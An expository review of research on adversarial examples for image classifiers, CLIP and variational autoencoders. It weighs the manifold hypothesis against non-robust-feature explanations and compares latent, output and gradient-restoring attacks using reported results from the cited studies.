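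Their experiment with training sets of different sizes is more informative. It uses an on-manifold attack, which searches over the program's settings instead of over pixels. If g is the program and z the settings that produce an image, the attack looks for a small change ζ that maximizes the classifier's loss on g(z + ζ). In this experiment, no setting could change by more than 0.3. The attack could succeed, but successes were much harder to find than with ordinary attacks. Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, as the second premise of the manifold argument predicts.

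Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial images are generalization errors, like those found by chance in a test set. In line with this, training on such images lowered the test error, especially when there were few other training images. Training on ordinary adversarial images made the task harder, and on FONTS the classifier needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy on unaltered images.

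Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, took the approach further with far more data, training a ResNet-34, a common image network, on 66 million images without repeating any. The images, called Squiggles, each show one curve in 60 by 60 pixels, and the task is to classify whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from 100 points, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions, while the pixel space has 3,600. The program also computes the correct label of any curve, including one that an attack has altered.

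| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | On-manifold, at the most effective of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With pixel noise | Pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 92.84% |

The pixel attack and the on-manifold attacks, which change the settings of the curve, are not directly comparable in size. But the largest on-manifold attack was 256 times the size of the smallest, and none did nearly as much damage as the pixel attack. Large on-manifold steps often changed the true label or produced a curve that was easier to classify.

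About half of the ordinary test errors, but only 6% of all test images, lay very close to the true boundary between the classes, where a tiny change to the curve would create or remove a crossing. On-manifold attacks also tended to find errors near the boundary, on images that people find ambiguous too. The pixel attack, however, worked on almost any image, including curves with a large and obvious loop.

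Training with pixel noise tests the manifold explanation directly because it supplies examples off the manifold. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, or a length of about 4.8, which is 32 times the attack's budget. Accuracy under attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This is strong evidence that the lack of off-manifold examples mattered, although noise also discourages steep responses in all directions, including along the manifold.

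Kindermans and Staats doubt that noise training would work as well on photographs. Earlier tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had found a much smaller benefit. When they doubled the resolution of the curves to 120 by 120 pixels, the ordinary classifier's accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the best on-manifold attack reduced it only to 98.62%, but pixel attacks became more effective. With noise training, accuracy under these attacks was 88.52% at a budget of 0.30, which is the same change per pixel as 0.15 at the lower resolution. The manifold was the same, but the noise had to cover a region around it with four times as many dimensions.

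### Errors on the manifold itself

On other data, small on-manifold perturbations are enough to cause errors. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a classifier that had to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point was on. They found errors on the spheres themselves, close to points that the classifier labelled correctly.

The geometry of spheres explains why. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one point in a thousand. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any given equator, and a cap that holds a thousandth of them begins only 0.14 above it. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about 0.14, whereas two random points are typically 1.41 apart. So even a very accurate classifier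 has errors near almost every point. The only exception is a classifier with no errors, such as one that classifies points by their distance from the centre.

This does not carry over easily to images, because it needs a high intrinsic dimension. In 20 dimensions, the same calculation allows an average distance of about 0.7, half the distance between random points. The spheres also have only one normal direction at each point, so they fail the first premise of the manifold argument. This example proves that a classifier can be vulnerable without any large unused space around its data, but not that image classifiers are vulnerable for the same reason. Kindermans and Staats add that "imperceptible perturbation" has no clear meaning for such data, since people cannot see points on a high-dimensional sphere.

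### When a learned model stands in for the manifold

Researchers have to estimate the manifold of real images before they can say whether a perturbation leaves it. They usually train a generative model and treat its outputs as the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained VAE-GANs for their on-manifold attacks on EMNIST, clothing pictures and photographs of faces. A VAE-GAN is a VAE with an additional network that learns to tell the VAE's outputs from real images. They trained a separate model for each class so that an attack could not turn an image of one class into an image of another.

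The attacks made visible changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. But some outputs were not convincing examples of their class, and most of the altered faces looked unrealistic. When a classifier fails on such an image, the image may be off the real manifold even though it is on the learned one.

The same difficulty affects the evidence for the dimpled manifold model. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel describe training as two phases, in which the decision boundary first moves close to the whole image manifold and then develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. The dimples can be shallow because the gradients at right angles to the manifold are steep, so a small step off the manifold crosses the boundary. On this account, adversarial training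 mainly deepens the dimples.

Plots of the boundary for a line in two dimensions and a plane in three show both phases. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the test images to the boundary fell in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated, which fits the model. But the boundary was already close before training began, so it had little room to move closer.

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with autoencoders and found the directions in which small changes to the code move the decoder's output. They then measured how far an attack had to move an image when they allowed all directions, only on-manifold directions, or only off-manifold directions.

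| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| L2 length needed, all directions | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| L2 length needed, on-manifold only | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| L2 length needed, off-manifold only | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Share of an ordinary attack's effect due to its on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
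| Share of all dimensions that are on the manifold | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Average L2 error of the autoencoder | 2.1 | 7.9 | 38.8 |

On-manifold attacks needed perturbations four to six times as long, and removing the off-manifold part of an ordinary perturbation eliminated nearly all of its effect. Shamir and colleagues take this as support for their model, but the last two rows of the table give reasons for caution.

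If a classifier responded equally strongly in every direction, the on-manifold part of an attack would produce 2%, 4% and 2% of the effect, matching its share of the dimensions. The measured shares are 8%, 4% and 2%. The number of available directions also explains why on-manifold perturbations are longer. When the gain is equal in m independent directions, an attack that combines them all gets √m times the gain of one, and an on-manifold attack has fewer directions to combine. These classifiers therefore do not appear to be especially steep off the manifold, and on MNIST they are, if anything, steeper along it.

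A classifier that responds equally steeply to changes along and off the manifold still has a defect, because a change straight off the manifold should not affect the label. The measurements fit the basic claim that training does not prevent the classifier from responding to such changes, but they give little support to the further claim that training makes the response steep.

The autoencoder's errors are a more basic problem. The average reconstruction was 26 times as far from the original image as the adversarial image was on CIFAR-10, and 260 times as far on ImageNet. The estimated manifold is thus far from the images relative to the size of the attack. This does not make the method meaningless, because it compares directions at the reconstruction. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder also learned only planes and cars, and the ImageNet autoencoder only goldfish and white sharks.

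Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) used a different estimate and reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, which examined how much of a classifier's failure is due to on-manifold perturbations. They computed the principal components of each CIFAR-10 class and confined attacks of equal L2 budget to either the 500 components with the most variance or the 500 with the least. Accuracy fell from 92% to 12% under attacks on the high-variance components and to 22% under attacks on the low-variance ones. Unrestricted attacks reduced it to about 5%.

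The top 500 components are a poor approximation of a manifold with perhaps 13 to 26 dimensions, so the 12% figure does not measure on-manifold failure. The comparison still counts against any account in which classifiers are most sensitive where the data vary least, because both attacks had 500 directions available and the one in the low-variance directions did less damage.

Xiao and colleagues, like Stutz and colleagues, also used generative models to attack classifiers. They report that these attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones, but for classifiers with standard training, their strongest attacks support this only on CIFAR-10, where the generative attack reduced accuracy to 3.4% and the ordinary attack to 5.4%. On MNIST the ordinary attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 3.9% compared with 10.7% for the generative attack, and on ImageNet both reduced accuracy to almost zero.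 The attack strengths are hard to compare because a small change to the generative model's latent code can change the image a great deal.

What happened after adversarial training is more revealing. The columns below give accuracy under each attack.

| Classifier | Ordinary attack | Attack through a generative model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on ordinary adversarial images | 95.5% | 15.5% |
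| MNIST, trained on generated adversarial images | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| MNIST, trained on both | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ordinary adversarial images | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on generated adversarial images | 3.2% | 26.7% |

Training against one attack gave almost no protection against the other. The two attacks therefore exploit largely separate weaknesses, and the manifold argument can explain at most one of them. Stutz and colleagues similarly found that the two kinds of failure responded differently to more data.

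### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

A rival explanation is that the classifier learned this sensitivity from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that images contain "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the label well, but people do not notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. Training for accuracy rewards a classifier for using them.

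A model with two Gaussian classes, which Xiao and colleagues borrow from that work, shows how this can happen. The classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, and the best classifier labels x by the sign of μᵀΣ⁻¹x. If the coordinates are independent, coordinate i gets the weight μᵢ/λᵢ, where λᵢ is its variance. Suppose the first coordinate has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally good evidence, since each mean is one standard deviation from zero, but their weights are 1 and 10. At the mean of the positive class, the score is 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. An attacker can bring it to zero by lowering the first coordinate by 2 or the second by only 0.2.

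The second coordinate varies so little that an estimate of the manifold might well discard it. Using it tilts the classifier's boundary toward the data, as Tanay and Griffin described, and here the tilt improves accuracy.

The main evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network, then used it to perturb each training image until the network assigned the image to another class. They labelled each perturbed image with that other class, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "dog", and trained a new network on these images alone. Nearly all of the labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test images with good accuracy. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, such as traces of its initial weights, the second network should have learned nothing useful about real images. The result suggests that the perturbations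 contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

In Shamir and colleagues' geometric reading, the attack on the first network moves all cats off the manifold in one direction and all dogs in the other. The second network fits its boundary to these displaced images and ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as compatible and think non-robust features correspond roughly to off-manifold directions. However, they list as an open problem why the same perturbations often fool networks with different designs and initial weights. This is easier to explain if the networks have learned the same features from the data.

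Some adversarial perturbations do not work through such features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran optimized perturbations to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. The perturbations hardly transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing that helped on real images. Finding them took an extra term in the objective, so ordinary attacks do not usually produce them. The evidence suggests that learned features account for a good part of what ordinary attacks on image classifiers exploit.

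The explanation is harder to apply to autoencoders, because capturing a coordinate reduces squared reconstruction error in proportion to that coordinate's variance. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate counts 100 times as much as the second. A linear autoencoder with a single code coordinate would capture almost nothing of the second, so the change that fools the classifier would barely move the code. If an encoder trained only to reconstruct is vulnerable, non-robust features are unlikely to be the main reason. The explanation applies to an encoder trained to match images with labels or captions just as it does to a classifier.

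### The same pictures with more pixels

If unused dimensions cause the vulnerability, the same pictures should be easier to attack at a higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192 networks in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task was to identify the generator. They shrank large originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each collection and resolution, they trained four network designs without a defence and with each of three kinds of defence.

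For each network, the study recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. As the resolution rose from 64 to 400, this distortion fell roughly sixfold on food pictures and more than twentyfold on generated pictures for the most robust network at each resolution. Forcing a particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than causing any error.

Much of the fall depends on how one measures the perturbation. A picture with 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many values as one with 64, so a perturbation of fixed L2 length has a mean squared change 39 times smaller. The L2 length needed to fool the most robust food classifiers rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, and for an undefended ResNet-50 on food it rose from 0.41 to 0.91. The perturbation still becomes fainter at each pixel because the image grows faster than the perturbation's length. This matches the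 flat-subspace case, where extra dimensions barely change the gradient but make the input longer.

For generated pictures, by contrast, the L2 length for an undefended ResNet-50 fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Identifying an image generator probably depends on faint traces in fine detail, which a higher resolution preserves. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest that the effect is stronger where classification relies on weak cues. This result favours non-robust features as an explanation over unused dimensions alone.

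The study also weakens a group of theorems that extend the argument about spheres to other data. One of them, by Shafahi and colleagues, states that a correctly labelled image has an adversarial perturbation of mean squared size γ with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)),

where n is the number of pixel values and U is the highest probability density of the image's class. If U stays bounded, the probability approaches 1 as n grows. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the volume each class occupies shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λn). For the seed photographs the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. A class squeezed into so small a volume must have a density of at least e^(λn), so the bound is useful only if πγ exceeds λ. Successful attacks had γ around 10⁻⁴ or less, which makes the bound negative and therefore empty. The volume estimates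 needed tens of thousands of artificially varied copies of the images, so they are rough, but the shortfall is a factor of thousands.

The theorems therefore don't show that adversarial images are inevitable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend they measured comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

### Regions that fill the space of images

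For each class, Salvatore and colleagues consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class, although it is a region of input space and is different from the data manifold. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the confidence passes 90%.

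For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no resistance to attacks, the participation ratio of the samples was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the nearest-neighbour method gave an estimate of at least 500. For photographs of one class, the same measures give about 10 and 20. On ImageNet, the participation ratio of the region exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class region fills so much of the space that every image lies close to every class.

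The comparison is less direct than these numbers make it appear, because Salvatore and colleagues use existing photographs to represent human perception, and these are a much smaller set than the images a person would accept. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so any image inside a high-confidence region can change slightly in every direction and stay inside. Strictly speaking, every such region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, whatever the network. So does the set of images that a person would confidently call a cat, because it includes pictures of cats with a little noise added.

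The participation ratio is better understood as a measure of how evenly the samples spread across dimensions. The samples start as uniform noise, which already spreads equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If a short move can bring any noise image into the class region, the samples will remain nearly as spread out as the noise. The high ratio and the short distance therefore both result from the same fact, that class regions pass close to almost every point.

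A simple model connects the dimension to the distance. If the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube, the average squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With D = 3,072, Salvatore and colleagues find a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 when d reaches D. In ordinary length, that is a drop from 22 to 7. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so filling the space does not by itself bring a class within reach of an imperceptible attack. The shape of the region must matter too.

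Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. More robust networks had class regions that were lower in dimension and further from random images, with the squared distance rising from near zero to about 600. Starting from photographs gave slightly shorter distances but the same pattern. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was still about 250, many times that of photographs.

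Samples from most regions looked like noise. Only robust networks produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, and only in classes with low-dimensional regions. One network classified 43% of test images correctly under attack, yet its samples were unrecognizable and the participation ratios of its regions ranged from about 1,400 to 3,000.

The trend supports a link between large class regions and vulnerability, but it does not show which causes the other. No one trained these networks to have low-dimensional regions. Robust training pushes the regions of wrong classes away from the training images, and this could be why their dimension is lower. A better test would be to train a network directly to have smaller regions and then measure its robustness.

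Salvatore and colleagues' account fits well with the manifold hypothesis. If training constrains a network only near a surface of about 20 dimensions, nothing prevents its class regions from spreading through the rest of the space. Their measurements are evidence that the regions do spread, at least in networks without robust training. Salvatore and colleagues nevertheless present their account as an alternative to the manifold hypothesis, which they consider incomplete because adversarial images also exist on the manifold.

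The same holds for CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. It was trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption codes that point in similar directions. An image's score for a piece of text is the cosine of the angle between their codes. For a prompt such as "an image of a cat", real photographs of cats typically score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that scored at least 0.6.

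At CLIP's full resolution, the participation ratio of these images was above 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of the same subjects. A control prompt of random letters had an equally large region, and samples for both kinds of prompt looked like noise. The size of these regions therefore depends on the image encoder and not on the prompt's meaning. An image that resembles no photograph can drive the encoder toward an arbitrary target code.

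These noise images match the prompt about twice as well as real photographs do, so their codes lie in directions that photographs seldom or never reach. An encoder can therefore map inputs off the data manifold to codes unlike those of real data. The search did not limit the size of the perturbation, so it does not show how small a change to a photograph would produce such a code.

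## Attacks on variational autoencoders

An attacker can change a classifier's label by pushing one output past zero, but making a VAE reconstruct a different image means changing hundreds or thousands of output pixel values together. Tabacof and colleagues tested how much harder this is with their targeted latent-space attack, in which a constant C controls how heavily distortion is penalized. They drew 25 random pairs of original and target images and attacked each pair with 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰. They did this for MNIST, using a fully connected VAE with 20 latent dimensions, and for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, using a convolutional VAE with 100.

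### The trade-off between distortion and success

For every attack, Tabacof and colleagues plotted two distances. The horizontal axis shows the length of the distortion as a fraction of the distance between the original and the target. The vertical axis shows how far the reconstruction is from the target, scaled so that 1 means the attack had no effect and 0 means the output is as close to the target as the model's reconstruction of the target is.

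Distortions just large enough to fool a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged. As the distortion grew, the distance between the output and the target fell almost linearly, then levelled off once the altered image had nearly the same code as the target. It levelled off well before a distortion of 1, and earlier on SVHN than on MNIST. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders. By tuning C by hand, Tabacof and colleagues found some altered images that still resembled the original but had a reconstruction close to the target. They had hoped that the distance would drop suddenly at some level of distortion, but it never did.

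The linear autoencoder for flat data behaves the same way. If an attacker moves an input's code a third of the way to the target's code, the reconstruction also moves a third of the way, so the plot is exactly a straight line. In that calculation, the line reached zero at a distortion of 0.64 or more when the encoder preserved lengths, and at about a quarter when the decoder had to enlarge the codes.

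A straight line alone does not show that a model is robust, because a linear autoencoder with a gain of 100 in some off-manifold direction would also produce one. That line would reach zero at a distortion of about 0.01, so gain has to be judged by where the curve levels off. On these data sets, the attacks did not find the very steep responses that the fifth premise of the manifold argument requires.

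### Why attacks on classifiers look different

Tabacof and colleagues ran the same procedure on classifiers. When they plotted the probability p of the wrong class against the distortion, they saw a sudden change that the autoencoders had not shown. They then plotted the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and got a nearly straight line, as they had with the autoencoders.

The difference comes from the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns unbounded scores into probabilities. With two classes, a logit of s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose an attack lowers the logit of the correct class from 10 to −10 at a constant rate as the distortion increases. At 40% of the full distortion, the logit is 2 and the probability is 88%. At 60%, the logit is −2 and the probability is 12%. Most of the drop in probability therefore happens within a fifth of the distortion range.

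Tabacof and colleagues conclude that the softmax makes classifiers easier to attack. The softmax does make the change look abrupt, but it doesn't make the label easier to change. The label depends only on which score is highest, so removing the softmax would leave every label the same. The flat-data argument gives a better explanation, which is that an attack only has to push the classifier's output across a threshold that is already close, while an autoencoder has no such threshold.

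### Attacking the code or the output

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked VAEs more successfully in *Adversarial examples for generative models*. They imagined a sender and a receiver who save bandwidth by transmitting only VAE codes. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, altered so that the receiver decodes it as a request for money.

"Adversarial Examples for Generative Models" (Kos et al.) compares three attacks on VAEs and VAE-GANs, and reports mainly the results for VAE-GANs because their reconstructions were sharper. The first attack alters the input image so that its latent code moves toward the code of a target image. The second alters the input so that its reconstruction matches the target's reconstruction. The third trains a new classifier to predict labels from latent codes, then alters the input until the classifier predicts the wrong label.

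The attack through the classifier can change an image's code without making the decoder produce the target digit. When Kos and colleagues used 4 as the target, the classifier read every altered MNIST image as a 4. But when they encoded the reconstructions again and classified the results, none was classified as a 4. Most of the reconstructions looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues suggest that the classifier is confidently wrong about codes far from those in its training data, so the attack finds codes that the classifier labels as the target but that the decoder cannot turn into a plausible digit.

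The attack on the code worked much better. With one particular 0 as the target, every reconstruction counted as a 0, whatever the original digit. But success depended heavily on the target. With one particular 8 as the target, no reconstruction counted as an 8, but with the average code of all the training 8s, between 12% and 100% did, depending on the original digit. These figures use the mean μ as the code. Drawing random codes around μ usually changed the reconstruction little, so the VAE's sampling step gave no real protection.

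The perturbations were larger than those that fool classifiers. On MNIST, the attack on the code used perturbations with an average L2 length of 2.96, or about a tenth of the range from black to white at each pixel. That is about three times the 1.01 that Shamir and colleagues needed to change a classifier's label on the same data. On SVHN, the average length was 2.80, or about 0.05 per pixel value. The attack produced a reconstruction of the target digit, 0, in 11 of 12 SVHN examples, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros, and two others could pass for either 0 or the original digit.

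Tabacof and colleagues also tried to attack the output directly, but only blurred it. Kos and colleagues found that the output attack worked about as well as the attack on the code for MNIST, and better for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. It failed on SVHN, where about 5 of 100 reconstructions could pass for zeros, compared with about 85 for the attack on the code. Because results vary this much, it is risky to infer from one failed attack that a model is robust.

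### Resistance that depends on the attack

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, measured resistance to attack as the area under the curve of distortion against distance from the target. An area near 1 means the reconstruction stayed far from the target at every distortion. They tested fully connected VAEs, convolutional VAEs and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up its image over several steps and can use an attention mechanism to focus on one part of the image at a time. They attacked each model using 20 pairs of images from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, with 51 values of C.

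The table gives the average area over the three data sets.

| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

These areas give a rough estimate of gain. If the curve falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a distortion h, the area under it is h/2. An area of 0.25 therefore gives an h of about 0.5, so a perturbation half as long as the distance between the two images moves the reconstruction all the way to the target, a gain of about 2. The lowest area across all models and data sets was 0.09, for one-step DRAW without attention on SVHN, which corresponds to a gain of about 5 or 6. These models amplify the perturbation,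 but not nearly enough for an invisible change to replace the image. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also judged the images by eye and found that no attack reproduced the target well without visibly changing the input.

They conclude that both recurrence and attention make DRAW more resistant, but the figures for 16 steps need a more cautious reading. Without attention, the area was 0.75 under the attack on the code but 0.26 under the attack on the output, about the same as for a simple VAE. A real attacker would use whichever attack works better, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Using the lower figures, the benefit of 16 steps is much smaller: the area rises from 0.19 to 0.26 without attention and from 0.33 to 0.47 with it.

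An area of 0.95 is also suspicious because fading the original into the target would give an area of about 0.5 against an autoencoder that copies its input faithfully. An optimized attack that does far worse than a fade has probably failed to find good perturbations, which tells us little about whether they exist.

The number of pixels did not predict which data were easiest to attack. Averaged over all models and both attacks, the area was 0.47 for MNIST, 0.31 for SVHN and 0.40 for CelebA, which has the largest images. If unused dimensions were the main cause of vulnerability, CelebA should have been the easiest to attack. The models also differed between data sets, though, so this is only weak evidence against the manifold argument.

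### Attacks with a fixed budget

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the penalty C with a limit of 1 on the norm of the perturbation ε. Their supervised attack brings the perturbed image's code distribution as close as possible to that of a target image. Their unsupervised attack has no target and maximizes ‖Jε‖², where J is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean μ. Under the L2 norm, the best ε lies along J's top right singular vector, the direction in which a small perturbation moves μ the most.

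Kuzina and colleagues also tried both attacks on β-VAEs, which multiply the KL term in the loss by a constant β. Earlier work had suggested that a larger β makes a VAE more robust. They trained models with β between 0.5 and 10 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. Raising β made the models look more robust in that the attacks moved the code distribution less, but the reconstructions remained closer to the target than to the original image.

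The arbitrary scale of the code probably explains this. A larger β pulls all the codes toward the prior. The average KL term fell from 22.5 at β = 0.5 to 3.9 at β = 10, so the code distributions of different images must overlap much more. An attack can then reach another image's code with a smaller shift, so the measured shift falls even if the attack is just as effective.

They also attacked NVAE, a hierarchical VAE trained on CelebA faces. Such a model has several levels of code, and the top levels tend to hold broad features while the lower levels fill in detail. Willetts and colleagues had found that a hierarchy of up to five levels adds no robustness by itself. Kuzina and colleagues found that an effective attack on NVAE should target only the top levels. They scored the visual similarity of each pair of images from 0 to 1.

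| Levels attacked | Altered and original inputs | Their two reconstructions | Reconstructions of altered input and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The altered faces looked nearly identical to the originals, but their reconstructions took on the target's pose, hairstyle and smile. When the attack covered eight levels, the reconstruction was slightly closer to the original than to the target, although the code had moved much further. The test was small, with 15 original faces and three targets, but it is the clearest case so far of a nearly invisible change having a large effect on a VAE's output. The reconstructions only partly matched the targets, so the result does not directly contradict Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, who wanted a close copy of the target.

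### The claim that autoencoders are inherently robust

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, argued the opposite, that robustness is an inherent property of autoencoders. They placed an ordinary autoencoder in front of an image classifier and attacked the two together. Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

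On MNIST, the autoencoder raised accuracy under PGD from 31% to 71% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 20/255, and from zero to 2.5% when the limit was 80/255. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder raised accuracy from 2.6% to 5.1% at a limit of 5/255, and from 0.2% to 0.6% at 10/255. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which has no fixed limit, left accuracy at about 10% on both data sets, with or without the autoencoder.

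Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to the features an autoencoder learns. Training for reconstruction does not use labels, so the code should depend less on the faint, predictive patterns that attacks on classifiers exploit. To test this, they trained an encoder on MNIST to both classify and reconstruct. Giving reconstruction more weight raised accuracy under PGD at 20/255 from 29% to 40%, but overall accuracy under attack fell again beyond a certain weight. The explanation is plausible because squared reconstruction error gives little weight to features with little variance.

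The improvement could also come from gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that an attack needs without removing the vulnerability. Kim and colleagues tested for this with perturbations made on substitute networks, a method that does not need the defended model's gradients. The autoencoder also helped against these perturbations, but Kim and colleagues accept that smaller gradients may account for part of the improvement on MNIST.

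Even if their explanation is right, the experiment measures whether a classifier keeps its label, not whether the autoencoder's reconstruction stays faithful. The perturbations were also designed to change the label. An autoencoder may be unaffected by a pattern that changes a classifier's label and still be vulnerable to one designed to attack the autoencoder itself. Accuracy under the stronger attacks is close to zero on CIFAR-10, so "inherent robustness" is too strong a description even for the labels.

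### Attacks that run out of gradient

A more fundamental objection is that weak attacks have made autoencoders look robust. Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2025), in *ALMA*, argue that many attacks on autoencoders fail because too little of the gradient reaches the input. They revised their attack in 2026 and renamed it GRILL.

An attack on the output backpropagates the gradient of the output error through every layer to the input. By the chain rule, this gradient contains the product of all the layers' Jacobians. If one Jacobian has a singular value near zero, the part of the gradient along the corresponding singular direction almost disappears. Ramanaik and colleagues call a layer ill-conditioned when its largest singular value is many times its smallest. Such a layer can greatly amplify changes in one direction and block the gradient in another.

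A small gradient isn't always misleading. If a layer shrinks changes in some direction a thousandfold, a small step in that direction is almost harmless. The gradient is misleading only if the network becomes steeper further along, at a point within the perturbation budget that an attack starting in a flat region may never reach. The singular values alone are therefore not enough to show that a model is more vulnerable than it looks, and a stronger attack has to demonstrate the damage.

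GRILL looks for it by maximizing a product. Let F(x) = g(f(x)) be the reconstruction and hₖ(x) the activations at layer k. The objective is

Δ(F(x + δ), F(x)) · Σ wₖ Δ(hₖ(x + δ), hₖ(x)),

where Δ is a distance and the sum runs over the intermediate layers. In the original version, the weights wₖ are smaller for ill-conditioned layers.

The gradient explains why the objective is a product. If A is the change in the output and B is the weighted sum, the gradient of AB is B∇A + A∇B. ∇A has to pass through the whole network, but each part of ∇B passes only through the layers up to k, so it can still reach the input when a later layer blocks ∇A. The factor A gives ∇B more weight once the output has started to change. An objective that only moved the activations would not be tied to the output in this way.

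Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL with existing attacks on the code and the output. Besides β-VAE and NVAE, they attacked TC-VAE, which penalizes dependence between code coordinates; DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder; and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. In the main tests, the attacker had to find a single perturbation that damages the reconstructions of many images. They also tested against a defence that resamples the code before decoding, using an adaptive attack that accounts for the resampling.

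The table shows how much more GRILL distorted the output than existing attacks did, and the L∞ budgets of the example images.

| Model | Ill-conditioned layers | Extra distortion, no defence | Extra distortion, sampling defence | Budget in examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Several | 38% to 57% | Up to 102% | 0.025 |
| DiffAE | Last layer of the encoder | 14% to 16% | Up to 15% | 0.25 |
| TC-VAE | None severe | Up to 13% | Up to 35% | 0.04 |
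| β-VAE | None severe | Little or none | Up to 78% | 0.04 |
| Masked autoencoder | None severe | Little or none | None | 0.09 |

Without a defence, the results mostly fit the explanation, because GRILL's largest improvement was on NVAE, the model with the most ill-conditioned layers. TC-VAE is an exception, and Ramanaik and colleagues accept that GRILL must have some benefit besides restoring gradients. The improvement of up to 78% on β-VAE under the sampling defence also needs another explanation, since that model has no severely ill-conditioned layers. The defence may obstruct the older attacks. It reduced the total distortion from every attack, so the higher percentages don't mean that defended models suffered more damage. The sampling defence is poorly suited to the masked autoencoder, which has no random code.

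Tests on NVAE support the proposed mechanism more directly. The distortion grew as GRILL included more layers, and adding the layers' losses did considerably less damage than multiplying them. GRILL's gradients were also more spread out than those of the best older attack, which clustered tightly around zero.

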